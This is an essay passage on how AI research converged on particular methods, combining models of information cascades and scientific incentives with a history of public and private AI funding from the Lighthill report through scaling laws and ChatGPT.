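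Ana and Ben are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they disagree, their hints cancel out and the next two researchers start afresh. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore wrong with probability

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16.

Adding a thousand researchers would not reduce that 16% chance of error, because their hints would not affect anyone's choice. If just 25 researchers pooled their hints and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Cascades also tend to start early, since the chance that ten researchers choose without starting one is about 1.3%.

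The exact figure depends on how people break ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an undecided person tosses a coin. Ben's choice is then less informative, and the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time.

A slightly better-informed leader can make matters worse. If Ana chooses first and her hints are right 71% of the time, while everyone else's are right 70% of the time, Ben and everyone after him do best to follow her, whatever their own hints are. The whole field then relies on one hint and is wrong 29% of the time. A respected laboratory that announces its choice first could have this effect without misleading anyone. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where the most junior judges voted first. Overconfident people can also help, because they act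 on their own hints and so reveal them to others.

Cascades break easily, however. A thousand researchers may be using method A when only two hints support it. If somebody publishes a result favouring B that is as informative as one hint, the next researcher with a private hint for B will follow it. Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can be enough. In an example from the 1992 paper, there is a 5% chance that the better option changes, but a more than 9% chance that the crowd switches. Arthur's lock-in, by contrast, gets harder to break with every adoption. A field that abandons its favourite method after one modest result was therefore probably in a cascade, while one that keeps it despite strong results for alternatives is more likely to have invested too much to switch.

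The model fits science imperfectly, because researchers publish their evidence as well as their choices. If everyone saw all the hints, the field would almost certainly settle on the better method. But researchers seldom publish failed pilots, and nobody has time to check everything. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch pointed out that even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory. Cascades also require all-or-nothing choices. If a researcher can shift a little time from A to B, the shift reveals some of what they know, and others can learn from it.

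Laboratory experiments support the theory better for groups than for individuals. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of this research, reports that groups of volunteers largely failed to use all the information they held between them, as the theory predicts. Individuals sometimes followed their own information when, according to the theory, they should have followed the crowd, and this helped those who chose after them. But they also failed to see that choices made late in a cascade carry no information, which made the cascades worse.

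### Sharing results too quickly

Publishing all the evidence prevents such cascades but may cause another problem. Kevin Zollman, the philosopher who wrote that review, showed in models from 2007 and 2010 that a community can settle on the wrong answer because its members share their results too widely.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the models with doctors and drugs. An old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion. In each round, they give the drug they prefer to 1,000 patients, then update their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Prescribing the old drug provides no evidence about the new one, so if all the doctors give up on the new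 drug, they never discover their mistake.

With a difference that small, about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients on the new drug would show fewer than 500 successes by chance. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad batches can make them all give up on the drug at once. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some will probably not see the bad results and will keep testing. Zollman found that rings took longer to agree but were more often right.

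Rosenstock and her co-authors reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions, at least 10,000 times each, and found that the ring's advantage usually disappeared. With ten doctors treating 1,000 patients each, the advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time. It was zero when the drug worked at least 52.5% of the time; at 52.5%, only about 5% of batches would be misleading. Large groups also hardly benefited. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right every time but took 1,977. The advantage was greatest for small groups with little data and nearly equal options.

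Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that restricting communication is an odd response to a shortage of data. It would be better to share everything and have some researchers keep testing the unpopular option, or to demand more evidence before anyone abandons it. The part of Zollman's work they found robust was that a community needs to hold a variety of opinions for a while. In his 2025 review, Zollman likewise says that diversity helps with hard problems and matters little for easy ones.

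In AI, this suggests that sharing results quickly does little harm when many groups compare methods that differ greatly in performance. The risk is greater for a new architecture that a dozen groups can afford to test only on a small scale, where a few disappointing runs could lead all of them to stop. The models are too optimistic about such cases because they assume that the new drug's success rate never changes. A research method often improves as people work on it, so a field that drops one early may have judged it at its worst.

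### What researchers get credit for

In the models so far, everyone is trying to find the better method, but real researchers also need jobs and publications. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), showed how these needs could spread poor methods through a field even if nobody cheats or prefers bad work.

Suppose one idea in ten is correct, and two laboratories each detect a correct idea 80% of the time. The careful laboratory tests 50 ideas a year and mistakes a wrong idea for a correct one 5% of the time. It gets about six positive results, of which 36% are false. The hasty laboratory tests 80 ideas a year and mistakes a wrong idea for a correct one 50% of the time. It gets about 42 positive results, of which 85% are false. If journals publish positive results and universities hire people with many publications, the hasty laboratory's students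 get more of the jobs and take its methods with them.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated a population of laboratories in which the most productive were the most likely to have their methods copied. The laboratories became less careful, and the share of false results rose. Having laboratories repeat one another's studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of studies of statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect, and found that power had not improved in the behavioural sciences despite decades of advice to increase it. Their theory predicts this, although researchers might have ignored the advice for simpler reasons, such as the cost of larger samples.

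This is the best case for thinking in terms of selection, because the field changes in a direction that none of its members chose. The model is about how carefully researchers work, but the argument extends to their choice of topic. If adjusting an existing LLM and reporting a benchmark score produces a paper in three months, and designing a different kind of system takes five years, researchers who adjust existing LLMs will train more students. Voss and Jovanović describe the same pressure when they complain about academics' need to publish.

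Ambition can also keep a field diverse. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who want the credit for being right may serve their field better than scientists who all pursue the most promising theory.

Suppose ten researchers can work on method A or method B, only one of which can succeed, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to get the credit. With all ten on A, it has a 60% chance of success, so each has a 6% chance of the credit. Someone who moved to B alone would have an 8% chance. If a second person followed, the two would share a 14% chance, or 7% each, which is still better than the 6.6% each of the nine people on A would have. A third person would have no reason to move, because three people on B would share a 17% chance, less than 6% each, while the eight still on A share 58%, or just over 7% each. With eight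 on A and two on B, the field's overall chance of success is 58% + 14% = 72%, compared with 60% if everyone had stayed on the more promising method.

A planner would move one more person to B. If seven people on A have a 57% chance, the total rises to 74%. Hopenhayn and Squintani described this crowding. Kitcher reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar incentive because he compared credit-seekers with high-minded scientists who all make the same choice, while Hopenhayn and Squintani compared credit-seekers with an ideal planner.

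Kitcher's argument works only if researchers know roughly how likely each approach is to succeed and get credit for success. If they judge B's chances by how few people work on it, they may never find out that it is worth trying. If they get credit for every paper, they will choose whichever approach produces papers fastest. They must also be able to switch approaches, and a researcher who leaves a large AI company may lose access to the computing power that the alternative needs.

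### Copying as a way out of bad solutions

Copying has benefits that these models leave out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) that people need one another's ideas to learn anything difficult.

Bengio started from a problem with training neural networks. A network learns through many small adjustments that reduce its errors, like a walker in fog who looks for the lowest point in a landscape by always stepping downhill. The walker can get stuck in a shallow valley, or "local minimum", with a much deeper one over the next ridge. In experiments by Bengio and his colleagues, networks that started from different random settings never ended up with the same solution. Training each layer separately first, which guided what it computed, led to better solutions that random starts did not reach.

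Bengio hypothesized that brains also learn by small adjustments and get stuck, and that other people's words work as hints. A child who hears adults name things, or a student who follows a course, starts closer to a good solution than they could have got alone. Different people also find different partial solutions, which others can combine. He argued that if people only copied ideas with small changes, doubling the population would at best double the speed of the search. Combining ideas could speed it up exponentially if people could improve the parts independently, but he conceded that in practice ideas depend on one another. He thought science was especially good at this because scientists can judge an idea separately from its author, for example through replication and blind review.

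Bengio offered these ideas as hypotheses and suggested ways to test them. Their starting point has since weakened, because Dauphin, Bengio and colleagues argued in 2014 that poor local minima are not the main obstacle in large networks, and researchers later trained very deep networks without the layer-by-layer hints. The point about combining ideas doesn't depend on neural networks, though. People can combine ideas only if they have different ones, so if everyone copies the same successful method, they eventually run out of different ideas to combine and copying becomes less useful.

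In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) explored that trade-off by simulating what happens when scientists take advice from AI tools. An epistemic monoculture is a community whose members all investigate things in the same way.

In the simulation, a research strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. AI can advise on the ten computational decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to recruit patients. In the main version, each of 100 researchers has the expertise to change ten decisions without help. In each round, a researcher may copy their most successful contact, try changing one decision, or ask the AI, and keeps the change only if it improves the strategy. The basic AI advises everyone to copy the computational decisions of whoever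 is doing best. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of conditions.

The basic AI reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average, but this was not always harmful. When the computational decisions had little to do with the other decisions, the community did better with the AI than without it, as long as people didn't use it too often. When the two sets of decisions depended heavily on each other, the AI helped little at best, and frequent use left the community worse off. The best researcher's data analysis didn't suit other people's experiments, and they wasted a round finding that out. Communities with broad expertise often gained early and lost later, because they settled on a decent strategy before anyone found an excellent one.

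Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two remedies. An AI that copied a random researcher from the top tenth helped only where the basic AI already did. An AI that recommended the best single change to each researcher's own strategy helped in a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved diversity or even slightly increased it. In a further test, the AI again copied one researcher's entire set of computational decisions, but it chose the set that would best suit the person asking. This also did much better than the basic AI, so much of the improvement comes from fitting the advice to the recipient.

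The paper acknowledges that its personalised AI is highly idealised. The AI knows every detail of a researcher's work and predicts the effect of each change almost perfectly. The simulated researchers also see at once whether advice is good, so bad advice sets them back only one round, whereas real scientists may follow it for years. The simulated researchers don't compete for credit, and they all have the same access to AI. The percentages therefore can't serve as forecasts for any real field. The finding that a loss of diversity can accompany either better or worse results still applies to real research, so a measured narrowing of AI research would not by itself show that the field had gone wrong.

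### Telling imitation from a justified response

Ana's followers respond sensibly to real information, so a belief formed by imitation can still be justified. The amount of independent evidence for the common choice matters more than whether researchers imitated each other. A chart of how many researchers use a method can't show how much evidence there is, because adoption rises in much the same way whether a thousand people tested the method or two did and the rest followed.

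If groups that can't see one another's choices test several methods and arrive at the same one, they are probably responding to its merits. Variation between places with the same published evidence suggests imitation. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch gave the example of tonsil removal, which in the late 1960s and 1970s was six times as common in New England as in Sweden, with no difference in evidence to explain it. In AI, one could compare laboratories with similar equipment and goals but different advisers and neighbours.

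It would also help to know what researchers do when their own results favour an unpopular method. In a cascade, they follow the crowd anyway. Publications won't show this, since people rarely write up projects they decided not to pursue, but laboratory records might. Surveys can include questions about it, and can also check whether researchers are right about what their colleagues believe.

An arbitrary setting or a mistake that recurs in hundreds of papers is another clue that researchers copy one another, because they can't all have reached it independently by responding to good results. Sperber's objection applies here too, since a default in a shared software library would produce the same pattern without anyone copying another paper.

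The most direct test is to give the neglected method the same tuning, computing power and skilled attention as the popular one, and compare them on new problems. Researchers rarely do this at full scale because it is expensive, but smaller comparisons can be informative. In the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, a deep neural network had an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Such a large gap on a public test gave researchers good reason to switch to deep learning for recognising images, whatever their colleagues were doing, but a much weaker reason to drop other methods for problems on which nobody had made such a comparison.

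## Historical records: public funding and the retreat from general aims, 1970 to 2010

Governments paid for most early AI research, and they left records of what they bought and why. Private letters sometimes show that the reasons officials gave in public were incomplete. But no archive can show what would have happened if officials had decided differently. Historians also prefer to study famous decisions, which can make these look more influential than routine grant decisions from the same period. Case histories are most useful for refuting general claims. For instance, one broad project that kept its funding for decades is enough to refute the claim that nobody would pay for such work.

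### American defence research after 1969

In the 1960s most of the money for American AI came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became DARPA in 1972. Its managers gave large grants to a few laboratories, mainly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and largely let them choose their own problems.

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Its supporters worried about the military's influence on science during the Vietnam War, and AI was not their target. Congress softened the wording a year later, but ARPA's managers kept asking what the armed forces would get for their money. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wanted every proposal to explain its aim, who would care if it succeeded and how to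 check its progress. These are sensible questions, but they favour work that produces testable results within a few years.

This affected the robot Shakey, a project with broad aims. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built it between 1966 and 1972 to combine vision, planning and movement in one machine, and it could find its way through several rooms and push boxes. ARPA declined to pay for a successor. According to Nils Nilsson, who helped build Shakey and later wrote a history of AI, the group turned to a program that would advise a mechanic on repairing equipment, and then to software for naval commanders. This supports the claim that funders neglected general intelligence as a goal, at least at one leading laboratory in the 1970s.

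Good results did not guarantee more money either. Between 1971 and 1976 DARPA spent about $15 million on programs that could understand speech. The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words with errors in fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which could recognize 1,011 words, met the target, though only for sentences that followed a very restricted grammar. The agency stopped the programme anyway and did not return to speech on that scale for almost a decade.

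### The Lighthill report

In Britain, James Lighthill made the case against general aims openly and in detail. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for a survey from Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was famous for his work on fluids and had no background in AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and four replies.

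Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or machines for particular jobs. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to be the bridge between them, and included programs that played chess or moved simulated blocks around a table. He thought A and C had clear aims and some respectable achievements, but B had neither.

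Lighthill's main argument was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten possible moves at each step has 100,000 sequences to examine after five steps and 10 billion after ten. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead. Programs had avoided this problem only when programmers gave them detailed human knowledge of one subject. His favourite example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements and was useless for anything else. He concluded that the evidence was fairly encouraging for highly specialised programs but "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs".

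Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research, the study of how any mechanism could behave intelligently. He argued that most of the field's new ideas and programming languages had come from this research, and that A and C would run short of ideas and trained people if the council supported only them. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics and don't expect to fly. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and pointed out that several ideas credited to AI were older or came from other fields.

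Sutherland supported AI research with reservations. He wrote that much British work on basic AI was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million immediately "would not be profitable". He wanted the council to support a few good people for five to seven years, bring in Americans and buy a suitable computer.

McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had named the field, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left out its main scientific activity, the study of problem solving apart from both applications and brains. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But he admitted that some of them had invented general schemes for intelligence and published predictions that failed, and he judged the field only moderately successful. He still expected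 that one of these general schemes would eventually prove adequate.

Lighthill predicted the timing of progress better than the optimists did. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. McCarthy had bet £250 on the progress of chess programs by 1978, and he lost. Lighthill reported the view that highly general systems with large stores of knowledge were not realistic in the twentieth century, and none appeared. That doesn't mean Britain should have stopped looking for them. Lighthill declined to base any research decision on what might happen after 2000. With a limit of about 25 years, almost any long-range research looks like a poor investment, however valuable it would eventually be.

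The archives also make Lighthill's survey look less independent. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used the private papers of Lighthill and Michie and found that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance. The council was worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. None of this makes his technical argument wrong, but it helps to explain why he applied it so much more harshly to category B.

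Many histories blame Lighthill's report for an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fell sharply. British academics and their funders did lose confidence in AI for most of a decade, but the report can't have been the only cause. Sutherland already thought British work was weak before it was published, American agencies independently turned towards practical work at about the same time, and the Edinburgh group had internal quarrels. In 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI again and, as Agar records, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill answered that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI there to flourish. Yearly totals of AI grants before and after 1973 would be better evidence of the report's effect than these opinions.

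### Expert systems and the race with Japan

The next boom was in expert systems, which fitted Lighthill's advice, though the boom's leaders may not have read him. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection". The most successful commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. It checked that customers' orders included all the parts needed to build a working machine, and by the mid-1980s estimates of its savings reached $40 million a year. Sales of expert systems and the special computers that ran them grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to more than a billion by the late 1980s.

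Governments then returned to broader aims, mainly because they feared one another. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason by logic, hold conversations and translate between languages. It cost more than $400 million. The engineers built working machines that made many logical inferences in parallel, but these never conversed like people. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast that few companies wanted special ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

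Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 with a budget of about £350 million over five years, about £200 million of it from the government. The programme renewed funding for AI under another name, "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and also funded work on chips, software engineering and user interface design. Alvey strengthened links between universities and companies, but did not give Britain the competitive computer industry its planners had hoped for.

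DARPA responded with Strategic Computing, a programme that cost about $1 billion over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history. DARPA chose three demonstrations (a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles) and hoped that work on them would also produce vision, speech and reasoning software for general use. The vehicle learned to follow roads at low speed. Little of the general software appeared, and DARPA moved money into faster computers. One of the agency's best-known AI successes of the period was a narrow system called DART, which planned military transport during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Officials said that it repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

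These programmes are strong evidence that governments sometimes paid for general aims after 1970. Together they cost nearly $2 billion, although much of this went on chips and conventional computing. They also show that governments can fund research for reasons unrelated to its promise. The British and American governments had evidence that Japan was trying to build machines that could reason like people, but no new evidence that such machines would soon exist.

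The commercial boom ended at about the same time as the public one. In 1987 the market for computers specialised for AI collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. XCON had thousands of rules, and engineers had to revise many of them whenever DEC changed its products. Most expert systems also failed badly outside their subject because they had no common sense. The second AI winter therefore hit narrow systems that companies had bought for profit. Investors had favoured narrow AI over general AI, but they also left it when it stopped making money.

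### How a judgement about neural networks hardened

Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project both used symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks, which led to today's dominant approach, were out of favour for most of this period.

In the late 1950s the US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's development of the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to sort inputs into two classes. The perceptron multiplies each number in an input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After each mistake, a learning rule adjusts the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such a network can never learn certain simple patterns.

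The simplest task the network can't do is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the network answers "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than t. It must answer "no" when both inputs are off, so t can't be less than 0. It must answer "yes" when either input is on alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least as large as t, so the network wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

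A network with an extra layer can do the task easily, but at the time nobody had a good way to train that layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" the extension to more layers would be sterile, though their theorems covered only networks without the extra layer.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed people on several sides and traced how the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. He argued that once a scientific dispute is settled, the losers find it steadily harder to make their case, because students learn the result without the argument, other researchers build on it, and the losers have few allies left. In a later article he described an "official" history in which Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress was impossible and researchers had to abandon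 neural networks. Specialists could still read Minsky and Papert's proofs in different ways. Olazaran attributed the official version to the growing power of symbolic AI, which by then had its own leaders and system for allocating resources.

Money contributed to this, but not simply because funders reacted to the book. ARPA supported symbolic AI on a much larger scale than the Navy supported Rosenblatt, and this gap existed before 1969, so the book can't have created it. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a secondary account, says Olazaran quotes a Navy research manager, Marvin Denicoff, on the gap. The book more likely gave people who already had money and students a good reason to ignore a rival.

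Olazaran holds that one side's technical superiority results from closing a controversy and so can't be its cause. This makes his account hard to test, because it rules out the possibility that symbolic programs simply did more in 1969. Some evidence supports that possibility. Neural-network researchers had run into trouble with training and slow computers before the book appeared, and some of them, including Nilsson, had already moved to symbolic AI. The revival also followed a technical success in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation, which traces errors backwards through a network to decide how to change each weight, could train the extra layers to do useful things.

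Paul Werbos described how to use back-propagation for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, but very few people noticed, as one would expect if researchers had stopped looking for such methods. The delay probably accounts for some years of the gap between 1969 and the deep learning of the 2010s, but not all of it, because the computers of 1975 could have trained only tiny networks.

### Why researchers chose problems they could measure

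By 1990 AI had disappointed its funders several times, and the label had become a liability. John Markoff of *The New York Times* reported in 2005 that, at the low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers. They said they worked on speech recognition, machine learning or planning, and these terms fairly described their work.

Progress on narrower problems was a better reason than embarrassment for retreating from general aims. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it gave every group the same recordings and had a government standards institute score their programs on new speech. Managers could see what their funding produced, and researchers could tell which methods worked and adopt them. Error rates fell year after year. DARPA later took a similar approach with races for driverless vehicles. In 2004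 no vehicle completed even eight miles of a roughly 140-mile desert course, but in 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Strategic Computing had worked on its driverless vehicle for far longer without producing a result that was as easy to judge.

Work on narrow problems also produced general methods. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM worked on turning speech into text. Because many phrases sound alike, the group chose between them using a statistical model that estimated which word was likely to come next. LLMs are trained on a similar task with far more text and computing power. One of the main ideas behind the most general systems of 2026 was therefore once part of a narrow product, which a funder who supported only work on general intelligence might have turned down.

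Several of the field's founders were unhappy with this retreat. Minsky said in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". In "Eye on the Prize" (1995), Nilsson described how the field had moved from general problem solvers to specialised programs, and predicted a return to general ones that would use the specialised programs as tools. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), he proposed an "employment test", which measures how many paid jobs a machine could do acceptably. He recommended building systems with a few basic abilities and teaching these systems the way people teach one another, rather than writing a separate program for every job.

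Nilsson was right about where the field would eventually go, but his test was of little help to funders in 2005. A system halfway to his goal might still have been unable to do a single job, so it would have scored the same as a system making no progress. Speech researchers could report that errors had fallen from 12% to 10%, but people working on general intelligence had no comparable number, so a manager who supported them had to trust their theories.

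### DARPA tries breadth again

In 2005 DARPA began a programme called Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) to develop designs for a whole mind, based on psychology and neuroscience. Teams produced the designs in the first phase, which lasted about a year. In the second phase, from 2007, they would have built agents that lived and learned in a simulated world.

Researchers on the programme designed a "cognitive decathlon", a set of tests of vision, memory, language, movement and other abilities, so that a system could earn credit for partial success across many of them. This dealt with much of the difficulty in Nilsson's employment test.

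DARPA cancelled the second phase before it started, reportedly because it seemed too ambitious. That explanation is second-hand, and DARPA doesn't seem to have published a fuller one. "Too ambitious" could mean that managers thought the designs wouldn't work, that building them would cost too much, or that success was too far off. Nobody built the agents, so the cancellation isn't evidence of whether they would have worked.

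DARPA did have some interest in breadth. From 2003 it also paid for CALO, an office assistant meant to learn from its user, organise meetings and manage information. The project combined many branches of AI, involved more than 300 researchers and cost about $150 million, according to press reports. It led to the company that created Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. DARPA was therefore willing to pay for an integrated system when managers could name somebody who would use it, which they could not do for BICA.

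### What AGI projects received

By then a small community had formed around the explicit goal of AGI. One of its best-known projects was OpenCog, free software for building a general intelligence, which Goertzel and others started in 2008. The Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with advanced AI, helped fund its start, and Google paid students to write code for it over the summer. A Hong Kong government technology fund later supported work on characters for computer games, so the team spent part of its time on that instead of on general intelligence. This piecemeal support makes Goertzel's complaint about minimal funding believable, though he was looking for money, and nobody seems to have published a full set of accounts.

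The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has made the best attempt to count artificial general intelligence projects. Its first survey, in 2017, found 45 active projects in 30 countries. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 in 37 countries, but most of the increase came from searching more thoroughly. The researchers also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so the number had hardly changed.

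Most of the 72 projects had about 15 or fewer full-time staff. Thirty were classed as small, meaning roughly five or fewer, and another 23 as having about 5 to 15. Only four had about 50 or more: OpenAI, DeepMind, and two Swiss-based brain-simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. If the other 68 had all been at the top of their size ranges, they would have employed about 1,000 people in total. This is only a rough ceiling, because the size classes were also based on publications, funding and part-time staff.

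More than half of the projects, 39, were at least partly in private companies, compared with 15 in universities and three in government institutions. Nine had military connections, mostly basic research grants from agencies such as DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research. The survey found no large government programme to build AGI. The number of university projects had fallen from 21 to 15 in three years, mainly because their leaders retired or moved to other work.

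The survey doesn't measure total spending, and its results depend on what counts as an AGI project. The researchers left out deep-learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI. Including all of deep learning would make support for general methods look far larger. The researchers did include the Human Brain Project, to which the European Union and its partners gave about €600 million over ten years, largely for neuroscience. Without that project, public support for AGI would look far smaller.

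Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reported on a panel of private investors at a 2018 conference in Prague. The investors said they stayed away from AGI because they wanted their money back within five to ten years and AGI was too distant. They thought governments should pay instead, although some suggested that private managers like themselves should decide how to spend the money. Not every investor reasoned this way. Google, for example, had bought DeepMind in 2014.

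### Whether the results or the money ran out first

Perhaps AGI projects had little money because they had little to show. If so, funders would have left after failures, stayed after successes and returned when somebody produced better evidence.

British support for AI fell after years of failed predictions, companies stopped buying expert systems when the costs became clear, and interest in neural networks recovered after back-propagation worked. Some architectures with broad aims kept their funding because they were useful. Soar, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon created in the early 1980s, controlled simulated aircraft in American military exercises in the 1990s. According to the *2020 Survey*, it was still active in 2020 and had military connections.

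Cyc is stronger evidence, because it had both a general aim and steady support. Doug Lenat began it in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked, by having people write down millions of everyday facts and rules. By 2002, according to press accounts, it had cost about $60 million, including $25 million from the US military. Cyc had some practical uses, such as analyzing terrorism, but it did not become a general intelligence. Lack of money is a poor explanation for that, at least compared with projects that had five staff. But Lenat may have chosen the wrong method, and another team might have used the same money better.

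In other cases, funding decisions depended on a new director's priorities, doubts about cost or competition between governments, rather than on results. DARPA stopped funding speech recognition after Harpy had met its target, and it ended BICA before anyone could know whether the designs worked. Japan's rivals spent heavily on AI in the 1980s because they feared falling behind.

The results also depended on money. A five-person team can write a theory of general intelligence and build a demonstration, but it can't easily test whether the design improves with a thousand times more computing power. That test turned out to be decisive for neural networks, and for decades nobody could have run it at any price. Nobody tested cognitive architectures at that scale. Their weak results between 1970 and 2010 were a good reason not to give them billions, but much weaker evidence that they could not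 have worked.

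## Investment and company records: the turn to general-purpose models

Neural networks got the large-scale test that cognitive architectures never had, and private companies paid for most of it. The companies' accounts, share offerings and contracts record what they raised, sold and promised to buy. Announcements are less reliable because they often combine money already in the bank with money that somebody may spend five years from now.

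### The first backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Its early investors included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype and worried about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 DeepMind demonstrated a learning method that could master several Atari video games from the images on the screen. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

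DeepMind had to file public accounts in Britain. For 2019 it reported a loss of £477 million on revenue of £266 million, and Google's parent, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. For 2020 it reported a profit of £44 million on revenue of £826 million. Its main customers were other parts of Alphabet, which could largely choose whether DeepMind made a profit, so the improvement is weak evidence of demand. The losses are more informative because they show that a large firm paid for research with general aims for years without a return.

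OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, and its founders announced pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI later said that donors gave about $130.5 million, or 13% of the amount pledged. Its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing, and in 2019 they set up a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July.

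Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Several of these backers cared about the long-term risks of AI as well as the return, so their investment is poor evidence of what ordinary investors thought at the time. They resemble the "nerdy" researchers in Acemoglu's model, who work on an alternative before it is profitable.

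### Scaling laws and ChatGPT

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's "loss", which is high when a model predicts text badly. Loss fell along a smooth curve as the models, the data and the computing power grew. If C is the computing power, and it is used as efficiently as possible, then

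loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Progress was expensive but predictable, and the trend held over a more than millionfold range of computing power.

This changed the decision that funders faced, because a laboratory could now train some small models, fit a curve and estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying for it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast the loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. People building a general system could now show managers a falling error rate, as speech researchers had long been able to do, while rival approaches to general intelligence had no comparable curve.

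The curve was limited as a guide to investment because it predicted a model's loss, but not which skills would appear or whether customers would want them. The original advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text was also mistaken. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model a quarter of the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text. The smaller model used about the same computing power and did better on most tests, so laboratories had been making their models too big.

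GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, gave investors a reason to care about lower loss. One model could translate, answer questions and write simple programs when given a few examples, so its owner could spread the cost of training over many markets. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was evidence of demand. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users after two months.

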